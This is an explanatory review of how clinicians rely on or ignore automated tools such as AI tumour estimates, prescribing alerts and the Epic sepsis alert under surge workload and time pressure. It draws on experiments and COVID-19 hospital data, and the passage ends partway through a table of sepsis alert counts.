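# Clinicians' reliance on automated tools and hurried reading when hospitals are overloaded

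## What a surge does to clinical work, and the terms for leaning on a tool

Hospital clinicians work with a growing amount of software that reads images, scores patients' risk, raises alerts and drafts notes. All of it makes mistakes, and hospitals rely on clinicians to catch them, which takes time. When a pandemic or another emergency brings in more patients than the staff can handle, clinicians have less time for each image, alert and message. They may start to accept automated output without checking it, or stop looking at it. Researchers have studied both habits for decades in aviation and medicine, but rarely in overloaded hospitals.

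On an overloaded shift, a physician from a surgical clinic might be covering twenty-two patients instead of the usual twelve, on a ward the hospital converted last week, alongside nurses who normally work in the operating theatres. Most of the patients have an infection that nobody in the building had treated three months ago. The screen shows a deterioration score next to each patient's name, and nine alerts are waiting. A chest X-ray has come back with an automated reading, and software has drafted a reply to a patient's daughter, which the physician only has to approve.

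Vineet Chopra of the University of Michigan described similar conditions in a 2021 editorial. According to *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, Chopra wrote of clinicians treating a virus they barely knew on unfamiliar wards, with changed teams and changed rules for making decisions. Clinicians who use automated tools must also review the output. The US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, calls the clinician "the final filter" for flagged images, sepsis warnings and drafted messages, and adds that people do not always review this output well.

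A surge is a period in which patient demand exceeds the staff, beds or equipment that a hospital normally has, so twenty extra patients may overwhelm a rural hospital but have little effect on a large one. A surge tends to bring three kinds of strain, which can also occur separately. Workload is the amount of work a clinician must do in a given period, such as seeing twenty-two patients in one shift. Time pressure means having less time for a task than the clinician would choose to take, such as forty seconds to read an X-ray instead of three minutes. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory and attention. It is high for a nurse who has to remember an unfamiliar ventilator protocol while adjusting four infusions, even with a single patient. A pile of routine repeat prescriptions is a heavy workload with little cognitive load, and a cardiac arrest puts a team under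 extreme time pressure over one patient. Experiments usually vary only one of the three, while a surge can raise them all.

### Deaths in overloaded hospitals

The harm a surge does is hard to measure because survival from COVID-19 improved during 2020, so a hospital whose surge came late could look safer for that reason alone. Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, addressed this by comparing hospitals under different loads while adjusting for patients' risk. They used the records of 144,116 adults admitted to those hospitals with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. For each hospital in each month, they calculated a surge index, which is the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by how ill they were, relative to the number of beds the hospital had before the pandemic. They ranked the hospital-months by this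 index and used the lower half as the baseline.

The odds that a patient would die in hospital or leave for hospice care rose at every step up the ranking. They were 11 percent higher than the baseline between the 50th and 75th percentiles, 42 percent higher between the 90th and 95th, and twice as high in the top one percent. At those doubled odds, a patient with a 15 percent chance of dying in a hospital without a surge would have had about a 26 percent chance. The pattern held on ordinary wards, in intensive care and among patients on ventilators. It was steeper in the summer than in the spring, although by then doctors were using steroids more and intubating more selectively. Kadri and colleagues estimated that 5,868 deaths (confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171), nearly one in four, were potentially attributable to the strain. A later analysis of 620 hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021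 attributed about 7,375 deaths, or one in five, to strain, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted* (2024).

These estimates are observational, and Kadri and colleagues name residual confounding as a limitation because patients at overloaded hospitals may have been sicker in ways that the records did not capture. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* applied a surge index to hospitals in Ontario and Alberta and also found that deaths among COVID-19 patients rose with it. Among patients with five other conditions, however, neither mortality nor length of stay changed significantly as the hospitals got busier. If hurried work harmed all patients alike, these patients should probably have shown some effect. Perhaps the hospitals managed to shield them, or perhaps the danger lay mostly in the care that COVID-19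 itself required.

The mortality figures also do not separate one cause from another. Overloaded hospitals were short of nurses, space and breathing equipment, and any of these shortages could cause deaths even if clinicians read every screen correctly. The surge index does not measure how long clinicians looked at X-rays or whether they opened alerts. The American studies give good reason to think that surges are dangerous for COVID-19 patients, but how much automated tools added to or reduced those deaths is unknown.

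### Reliance, and the ways it goes wrong

Decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, score, reading, draft or recommendation about a particular patient. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as a warning when two prescribed drugs interact. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) contrasts these with machine-learning systems, which derive their predictions from large sets of past cases and whose reasoning can be hard to inspect.

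Reliance is how far a clinician's final decision moves towards, or rests on, the tool's output, whether that output is right or wrong. For numerical judgements, psychologists often express it as a fraction:

reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20 percent, sees a tool's score of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved three quarters of the way toward the score. Calculating that fraction requires an estimate made before the doctor saw the score, and on a real ward there usually isn't one. Agreement with the tool is weaker evidence of reliance, since the doctor might have reached the same answer alone.

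Under this definition, relying on a tool can be the right choice. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, a doctoral thesis (Goddard, 2012), reports an experiment in which 26 British general practitioners each worked through 20 written cases. For each case they chose a prescription, saw advice from a simulated system set to be right 70 percent of the time, and could then change their answer. The doctors were right in 50.4 percent of cases before the advice and 58.3 percent after it. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 68 of the 520 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 27, so the advice caused some new errors but improved their accuracy overall. Had they followed it every time, they would have scored 70 percent. These figures treat all errors as equally serious, which they aren't in medicine, and the benefit depends on the tool staying as accurate as it was. But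 they show why more reliance during a surge would not be bad in itself, and why the concern is whether clinicians can still tell good output from bad.

Mosier and Skitka, two psychologists who worked on aviation, introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for people's habit of using a machine's cues as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to commission errors, in which people follow output that is wrong, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the tool gave no warning. Bogun's 2004 study of heart tracings, summarised by Goddard, found commission errors in ordinary hospital practice. Software had wrongly labelled the tracings of 382 patients as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the physicians who had ordered the tests failed to correct the label for 92 of them. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment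 as a result, including blood thinners. A radiologist makes an omission error by passing over a tumour that the software left unmarked. Skitka and colleagues measured omission errors in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Students caught 59 percent of the events that a monitoring aid failed to announce, compared with 97 percent for students working without an aid.

Noticing a discrepancy does not always prevent a commission error. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a mix-up between Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem as the right entry in the ordering system. A nurse later saw that the display on the dispensing cabinet did not match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, and trusted the display.

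Complacency, which is related to automation bias, is poor monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Challen and colleagues say that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Roughly, complacency concerns how closely someone watches the system, and automation bias concerns the decision that follows, but the boundary is blurry and Goddard concedes that the literature defines neither term well.

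Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure or suggestion seen. It can make clinicians rely on a tool too much or too little, depending on whether they see its suggestion or form their own opinion first. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. In a 2003 experiment by Berner and colleagues, physicians wrote down their own diagnoses before consulting a diagnostic program. In 83 percent of the cases where they had not initially considered the correct diagnosis, they still had not considered it after consulting the program. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison,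 but they suggest that clinicians who have already formed an opinion are less likely to change it, whether the tool is right or wrong. A rushed clinician may read the tool's output first and never form an independent opinion.

Clinicians can also rely on a tool too little. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts unread after seeing many unhelpful ones. Aviation researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect. As false alarms multiply, operators respond more slowly and, in extreme cases, ignore the alarm. Cursory reading is broader and means looking at an image, note, alert or draft too briefly to detect the errors it may contain. A clinician who reads this way may sign a faulty draft or dismiss a sound alert, and this kind of reading can happen even when no software is involved.

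Unlike these problems, which concern the person, dataset shift concerns the tool. It occurs when patients or practice change, so that a model's input differs from the data it was built on. Challen and colleagues, who call it distributional shift, cite a model for predicting acute kidney injury that produced more and more false positives as the condition became less common over the years. A new epidemic disease could change a hospital's patients within weeks. Challen and colleagues also describe how the two kinds of failure can combine. A tool that has been reliable for years is used on a patient unlike those in its training data and still produces a confident prediction, and a busy clinician with no reason to doubt it stops looking for alternatives. In a surge, staff may have the least time to check a tool just when its past record has become a poor guide.

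### Two predictions about short time

A clinician can act on a tool's output, check it against the patient and the record, or disregard it. Checking is nearly always the slowest option. To confirm an automated reading of an X-ray, a doctor has to look at the whole image, perhaps call up an older one, and examine the patient again. Clinicians are most likely to skip this step when they are short of time, and two predictions differ on whether they will then act on the output unchecked or disregard it.

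One possibility is that clinicians will accept more of a tool's answers during a surge because they have no time to work out their own. According to PSQH, people tend to choose the option that takes the least thought, which often means following the technology, and heavier workloads and time pressure are likely to strengthen this tendency. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, offers some support for the idea that the effort of checking matters. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the output was complicated to verify, and they linked it to cognitive load. They also noted that few of the studies had tested the effect statistically against a control condition.

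The other prediction is that clinicians will ignore more of their tools' output, because reading it takes time. An alert interrupts, a score needs interpreting, and a long draft may take longer to read than a short note takes to write. A doctor who is behind may close the window and fall back on habit. General psychological research also supports this prediction. Goddard, surveying research on decisions under time pressure, reports that hurried people simplify their tasks and disregard much of the available information, filtering some of it out and ending their search early. Goddard infers that they will turn to decision aids to compensate, but an aid's output is also information, so they may disregard it too.

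On busy days, clinicians might accept more of a tool's output or ignore more of it. Either habit could produce more errors, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting errors alone. They also need to know which outputs were right. If clinicians accept more, wrong output should do more harm and correct output should prevent more mistakes. If they ignore more, both effects should shrink, and decisions should move closer to what they would have been without the tool. Cases where the tool failed to give a warning are also useful, because a missing alert can mislead only a clinician who was relying on it. Both habits might occur on the same ward, depending on what happens when the clinician makes little or no effort, since a drafted message goes out after one click, whereas a dismissed alert disappears.

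### Where the claim about time pressure comes from

The "accept more" prediction has influenced medical writing more than the other, largely through one systematic review. In *Automation bias* (2011, in print 2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. They listed workload, task complexity and time constraint among the conditions that influence automation bias, reasoning that all three put pressure on cognitive resources.

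The review gives reasonably good evidence that automation bias exists in medicine. In the thesis, a longer account of the review, Goddard pools four controlled studies, three on heart tracings and one on drug infusions for children. Clinicians given erroneous computer output made wrong decisions 54 percent of the time, against 42 percent for those given no output, a 26 percent relative increase in risk. However, these studies did not compare busy clinicians with unhurried ones.

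The clearest evidence that workload increases reliance on automation concerns complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with no pilot training monitored an automated engine display while they also steered and managed fuel. They detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. In a second experiment, where the display was their only task, participants detected nearly all of the failures. The other evidence is weaker. Biros and colleagues had 40 military graduates work on a radar simulator and found that those who distrusted the automation used it somewhat more as their task load grew. Goddard points out that they measured use in general, not whether anyone followed wrong advice. Dixon and Wickens had students, many of them licensed pilots, monitor simulated drones, and Goddard takes the result to show that dependence on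 automation grows with workload. But in the figures the thesis gives, detection with an aid prone to false alarms was 68.8 percent under both low and high workload. In a study by Xu and colleagues, harder trials instead improved performance, apparently because people inspected the raw data more closely.

There was even less evidence on time pressure. The review chapter's discussion of causes cites one study, in which Sarter and Schroeder tested 27 pilots on in-flight icing. They varied the type of display, the use of the autopilot, the location of the ice and the accuracy of the aid, but not the time available, so the idea that haste pushes people towards the aid was an interpretation, not a result. Elsewhere, Goddard cites an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues in which time pressure sharply reduced both the search for information and the accuracy of diagnosis. That finding is relevant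 to how people check and makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that rushed doctors follow wrong output more often.

Goddard planned to test directly whether time pressure makes doctors over-rely on automation. The original design for the prescribing experiment gave one group of doctors 20 to 30 seconds per decision and the other no limit, and called for at least 72 participants. Only 26 completed the study, so Goddard dropped the time-pressure comparison. The claim has since become common anyway. AHRQ, for example, describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation "particularly under conditions of time pressure or high workload". Testing whether that is true of clinicians requires experiments that limit their time and deliberately give them wrong output.

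## Experiments that put clinicians under time pressure with an imperfect tool

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, with a ten-second countdown and an AI that made real mistakes. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Pathologists often make this estimate before a genetic test, because the test works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing, for instance, requires 25 percent tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 35 percent when the true figure is 15, the laboratory may run the test and miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Estimates that are too low usually do less harm.

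Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye, and their estimates often differ widely. The task is harder because the percentage is based on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and a few large tumour cells can fill more of an image than many small inflammatory ones.

Twenty-eight people completed the experiment online: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician who works with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, ten images came with the countdown and ten had no time limit.

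The researchers trained a cell detector on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others, one of them of colorectal cancer. Its estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially too high or too low on the rest. These errors came from dataset shift; the researchers did not plant them. The screen marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed typical examples to explain its reasoning, which may have made participants trust it more.

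### Accuracy with and without the countdown

Errors in this table are average distances from the true value, in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements lost to wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

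Participants were more accurate overall with the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI seemed to help more under the countdown, cutting the error by 3.1 points compared with 1.8 without time pressure, but the difference between these gains was not significant. On average, hurried readers with the AI came closer to the truth than unhurried readers without it. However, everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and this weakens the argument for using such a tool in an overloaded laboratory.

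The countdown had a smaller effect than one might expect. Unaided readers were 1.7 points worse with it, with a p-value of 0.045 on a one-tailed test, which tests only for a decline. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.09. Many pathologists make this estimate quickly anyway, so ten seconds may not have felt very short.

The AI's benefit disappeared when Rosbach and colleagues judged estimates only by whether they fell on the same side of the 25 percent threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, participants switched from the opposite side of the threshold to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The AI still brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but an error of two points can matter near the threshold, while an error of twenty points elsewhere on the scale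 may make no difference to the test.

The 38 harmful changes, about 7 percent of all readings with AI, were split evenly between the two time conditions. With so few cases, this alone is only weak evidence against the idea that hurried clinicians accept wrong advice more often. If each reading is treated as independent, the data are compatible with harmful changes being anywhere from half as common to almost twice as common under the countdown.

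Hurried participants ended up further from the truth when they made a harmful change, by 27.8 points against 19.4 without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent, but they base this on descriptive figures without a significance test. The errors varied so much from case to case that, with 19 cases on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of eight points. An earlier account of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that reliance in these cases was 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without. This points the same way but rests on the same 38 readings. The finding on severity is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is not yet established.

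### How the experiment measured reliance

The stronger evidence for an effect of time pressure is the rise in reliance across all the images. The researchers calculated it with a variant of the fraction introduced earlier:

reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the participant's first estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the participant's final estimate. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. A participant who sticks to the first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's figure scores 1. When the final estimate lies between the other two, this formula gives the same result as the simpler fraction. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if time pressure had no effect).

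A small rise like this can change a decision. Suppose a sample contains 20 percent tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 17 percent, and the AI estimates 33 percent, which is 16 points higher. With a reliance of 0.48, the pathologist moves up 7.7 points to 24.7 percent, just below the threshold for sequencing. With the hurried reader's reliance of 0.54, the pathologist moves up 8.6 points to 25.6 percent, which is above the threshold.

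The same arithmetic may explain why harmful changes did not become more common in the experiment. In the example, the pathologist crosses the threshold once reliance exceeds 0.5, or (25 − 17) ÷ (33 − 17). Each combination of first estimate and AI estimate has its own tipping point, and a rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 changes the outcome only if the tipping point lies between those values. If tipping points were spread evenly from 0 to 1, crossings would increase in proportion to reliance, from 19 to about 21. Two extra errors would be too few to detect with 280 readings in each condition. If the effect is real, a laboratory that handled tens of thousands of samples during a surge would have many more extra errors.

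The reliance figures are also open to doubt because the formula ignores direction. A pathologist who starts at 17, sees the AI's 33 and retreats to 9 scores 0.25, the same as one who moves towards the AI and settles on 21. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, so they also fitted a statistical model that keeps the direction and treats the final estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the participant's estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. With it, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so hurried participants still gave their own judgement more weight, but only slightly.

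A more serious problem is that people rarely give the same estimate twice. A pathologist who said 17 percent two weeks ago might say 21 today without any advice, and if the AI's figure was 33, the formula would give a reliance of 0.25. If haste makes estimates more erratic, measured reliance will rise even though the AI has no more influence than before. The weighted model does not fully solve this. The AI's figure and the participant's first estimate are both estimates of the same true value, so when first estimates become noisier, the model tends to shift weight to the AI. The experiment had no comparison group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how much of the change was noise. The extra reliance is probably real, since it appears in both analyses and fits most of the other research, but its size is uncertain.

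More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, the same amount by which the countdown raised it. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Still, staff moved to unfamiliar work during a surge could rely on a tool more because they are inexperienced as well as hurried. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. On average, using the AI raised confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

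*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to examine what happens when the AI agrees with a pathologist's mistaken first estimate. Participants tended to follow the AI more closely when its figure was near their own wrong one. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, since people short of time often fall back on what they already believe. Reliance on the AI did rise under time pressure, but it depended less on whether the AI agreed with the participant. Hurried pathologists may have compared the AI's figure with their own judgement less carefully and given it more weight whether or not the two agreed.

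### Prescribing errors without a time limit

The best-known experiments on wrong advice in medicine concern prescribing, and none of them shows the effect of a time limit. Goddard planned to compare hurried and unhurried general practitioners but dropped the comparison after the first round of recruitment brought in only one doctor.

The experiment still helps to judge how strongly wrong advice sways doctors who are not in a hurry. They made harmful changes in 27 of the 156 cases with wrong advice, or 17 percent. The share of all cases was only 5.2 percent, but that figure includes the many cases in which the advice was correct. The 7 percent in the pathology experiment has the same drawback because it is a share of all readings. A tool that became less accurate during an epidemic could cause many more errors even if clinicians treated its advice as before. Goddard also found that doctors'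 trust in the system, their confidence and the difficulty of the case influenced how often they changed their answers. Less experienced doctors changed their answers more, but they did not make significantly more harmful changes.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found a much stronger effect, also without a time limit. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for them. In three cases, the prescribing software warned about the dangerous drug. In three others, it gave no warning about that drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were switched off, and the students knew this.

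Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49 percent of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8 percent, and faulty ones raised it to 78 percent. In these omission errors, the students apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the drug was safe. They also made commission errors, leaving out the safe drug in 64 percent of cases when the software warned against it, compared with 7 percent without alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself.

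People can rely heavily on faulty software even when they have plenty of time and a warning to check it. The students had little prescribing experience, and their mistakes could not harm real patients, so doctors on a ward might well do better. But if over-reliance is already common in calm conditions, giving clinicians more time alone will not remove it.

Lyell and colleagues also tried to make the work more demanding. Simple cases had three medicines and six relevant facts about the patient, while complex ones had eight medicines and 17 facts. In some of the simple cases, they interrupted students with a dose calculation. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. When the alerts were faulty, students missed the dangerous drug in 79 percent of simple cases, 79 percent of interrupted ones and 75 percent of complex ones.

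The experiment was a poor test of whether workload matters. Students without alerts missed about as many dangerous drugs in simple cases (46 percent) as in complex ones (48 percent), so the complex cases may not have been much harder. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still on the screen and students had plenty of time to finish it. A doctor on an overloaded ward may spend ten minutes with another patient before returning to the computer, and is interrupted more than once per prescription.

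In a 2018 paper, the same group reported that students who made omission errors in this kind of prescribing task had a lower cognitive load than those who avoided them. The errors and the low load may have had the same cause. A student who sees no alert, assumes that everything is fine and never opens the drug reference does less work than one who checks every drug, and misses the problem. The finding may therefore be compatible with the theory that overloaded people lean on automation, although it seems to contradict it. Clinicians in a surge might skip checks on patients without an alert to save effort for others. Their load on the cases that went wrong would then be low, even though their total workload was very high.

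The pathology experiment could not show whether haste increases omission errors, because its AI gave a number for every image. This is a considerable gap in the evidence, since many hospital tools, including sepsis alerts and drug warnings, display something only when they detect a problem.

### Time limits in luggage screening and face matching

Researchers outside medicine have varied the time available more often, usually with volunteers who had no special training. Their results are inconsistent. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, working alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the search, and people did worse with less time whether or not they had an aid. When the advice came after the search,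 in another experiment, only the people who worked alone did worse with less time.

Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is short. However, the results that Rieger and Manzey summarise are about accuracy, which is only an indirect sign of reliance. People working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If time pressure had made them follow the highly reliable aid much more often, their accuracy should have risen towards the aid's, and it did not rise in either experiment. This is a reason to doubt that time pressure always increases reliance, but it does not show that reliance fell.

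In a related experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how thoroughly 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for weapons. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second before it was covered in grey. They then moved a small window over it with the mouse to see what was underneath, which let the computer record how much they inspected. Those given five seconds per bag detected weapons less well than those given ten, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag contained no weapon. An aid that was right 85 percent of the time did not compensate for the lost time, and people performed worse with it overall.

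Other studies support the prediction that people accept more of a tool's output when rushed. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a drone simulation, and those with less time depended more on the automated aid. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to disregard a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure complied with the aid and matched or exceeded its performance.

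The most informative of these experiments tested face matching. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's answer and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. They changed their answers in 17.7 percent of trials after two seconds of viewing and 14.8 percent after ten, and the system improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern, but the effect was not significant, perhaps because the photographs were too easy to match.

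When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44 percent in the two-second condition, 45 percent in the five-second condition and 31 percent in the ten-second condition. The difference between conditions was not significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. As in the pathology experiment, overall reliance rose with time pressure, but the effect on harmful errors remained uncertain.

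### Why relying more can be sensible

Hua and colleagues offer an explanation for the extra changes of mind. After a two-second look, people made more mistakes, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right and had more chances to change their answers. They were also much more likely to change when they felt unsure. Even when the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer in 33 percent of trials, compared with 7 percent for those who had said they were definitely right. Haste might therefore increase reliance by weakening people's own judgement, without making them less critical of the machine.

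A standard result in statistics shows how much extra reliance would be justified. When two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate way to combine them is to give the tool this weight:

weight on the tool = (reader's typical error)² ÷ [(reader's typical error)² + (tool's typical error)²]

In the pathology experiment, the average unaided error was 13.55 points without the countdown and 15.29 with it. If the AI was about as accurate as an unhurried participant, which is plausible because some participants outperformed it and others did not, the best weight on the AI would be 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance of 0.48 and 0.54, so the hurried pathologists may have increased their reliance by roughly the right amount. This calculation is only an illustration because it assumes independent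 errors, and errors by pathologists and an AI looking at the same image are unlikely to be fully independent.

A reader can give the AI a sensible weight on average and still fail to notice when it is badly mistaken. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants therefore seemed able to tell good advice from bad to some degree, though bad advice still influenced them. Some of the difference is probably an artefact, because a participant whose first estimate was unusually poor would tend to do better at the second attempt anyway. The researchers did not report these weights separately for hurried and unhurried readings. A smaller gap between them under the countdown would mean that haste had damaged participants' ability to judge the AI, which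 matters more for safety than a rise in average reliance.

The experiments also differ in what the time limit restricted. Hua and colleagues limited only how long people could see the photographs, and then let them consider the system's verdict for as long as they liked. The pathologists had ten seconds for both the tissue and the AI's percentage. They could read the percentage in a moment, but checking it meant going back to hundreds of cells, which favours accepting it. A prescribing alert with several lines of text takes longer to read, and a rushed doctor might prefer to dismiss it. This could partly explain why time pressure raises reliance on some tools and lowers it on others. But the luggage aid's advice was just as quick to take in, and Rieger and Manzey still found no benefit from time pressure. People's trust in the particular aid may also have mattered.

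### A countdown and a queue of patients

The ten-second timer that Rosbach and colleagues set for each image differs from the time pressure of a surge. They point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, and they suggest that their participants may have behaved differently than they would at work.

Clinicians working through a queue can decide how to divide their time. A radiologist with 30 images and ten minutes has an average of 20 seconds per image, but could spend five seconds on each of 20 easy ones and 50 seconds on each of the ten that look difficult. A countdown on each image prevents this, whereas a queue lets a clinician who doubts the tool's answer stop and check it. The clinician may also be able to postpone the case, ask a colleague or order another test, although each of these makes work for somebody later.

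The pressure to accept a tool's output could be stronger on a busy shift than the experiments indicate. In the pathology experiment, each image had its own ten seconds, so a participant who agreed with the AI after three seconds gained no extra time for the next image. When patients are queuing, clinicians can use every second saved on one patient for the next, and checking a result that turns out to be correct feels like wasted time. Hua and colleagues mention earlier research in which a single time budget for a whole task harmed performance more than a limit on each trial. They recommend testing reliance on facial recognition with a single budget, such as ten minutes for all the photographs.

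The pressure also lasts much longer in a hospital. Ten images at ten seconds each take less than two minutes of timed work per round, while a surge can last for weeks. Tired clinicians may check less, but they may also have learned from experience which of a tool's outputs to distrust. The pathologists had no chance to learn this from 20 images.

Clinicians with a queue may also divide their time according to the tool's output. If a radiologist spends five seconds on each image that an AI has marked as normal and 50 on each one it has flagged, a tumour that the AI missed will get only five seconds of attention. The radiologist might accept every normal result without having formed an independent opinion about any of the images.

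## A sepsis alert during the first COVID-19 wave

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned staff about sepsis, because nurses were receiving more alerts than they could handle. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. The nurses were under real pressure rather than a time limit set for a laboratory study, but nobody recorded what they did with each alert.

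The software was the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies the electronic health records that many American hospitals use. Epic released the model in 2018, and by 2021 it had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### What the score takes in and who gets the alert

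The first version of the model used information already in the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and updated its score every 15 to 20 minutes. It was a logistic regression, which gives each item a fixed weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic worked out the weights from the records of three unnamed health organisations, which did not include Michigan.

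In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees such tools, explains that the score is meant to be the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its alert to appear at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Taken literally, a score of 6 means a 94 percent chance that the patient will not develop sepsis in that time. Hospitals accept so many false alarms because missing a case is much worse than checking a patient unnecessarily, but the alert therefore depends on staff having time to check.

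Each hospital decides who receives the alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two county emergency departments where the alert interrupted physicians and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of at least 6. Whoever receives it has to examine the patient, look at recent results and decide whether to order blood tests, antibiotics or fluids. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, tried to limit the interruptions by sorting patients into four risk categories and interrupting staff only for the top two.

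### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues measured how much the number of alerts had grown. They collected the model's scores between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020 from hospitals in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They lined up the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

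| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

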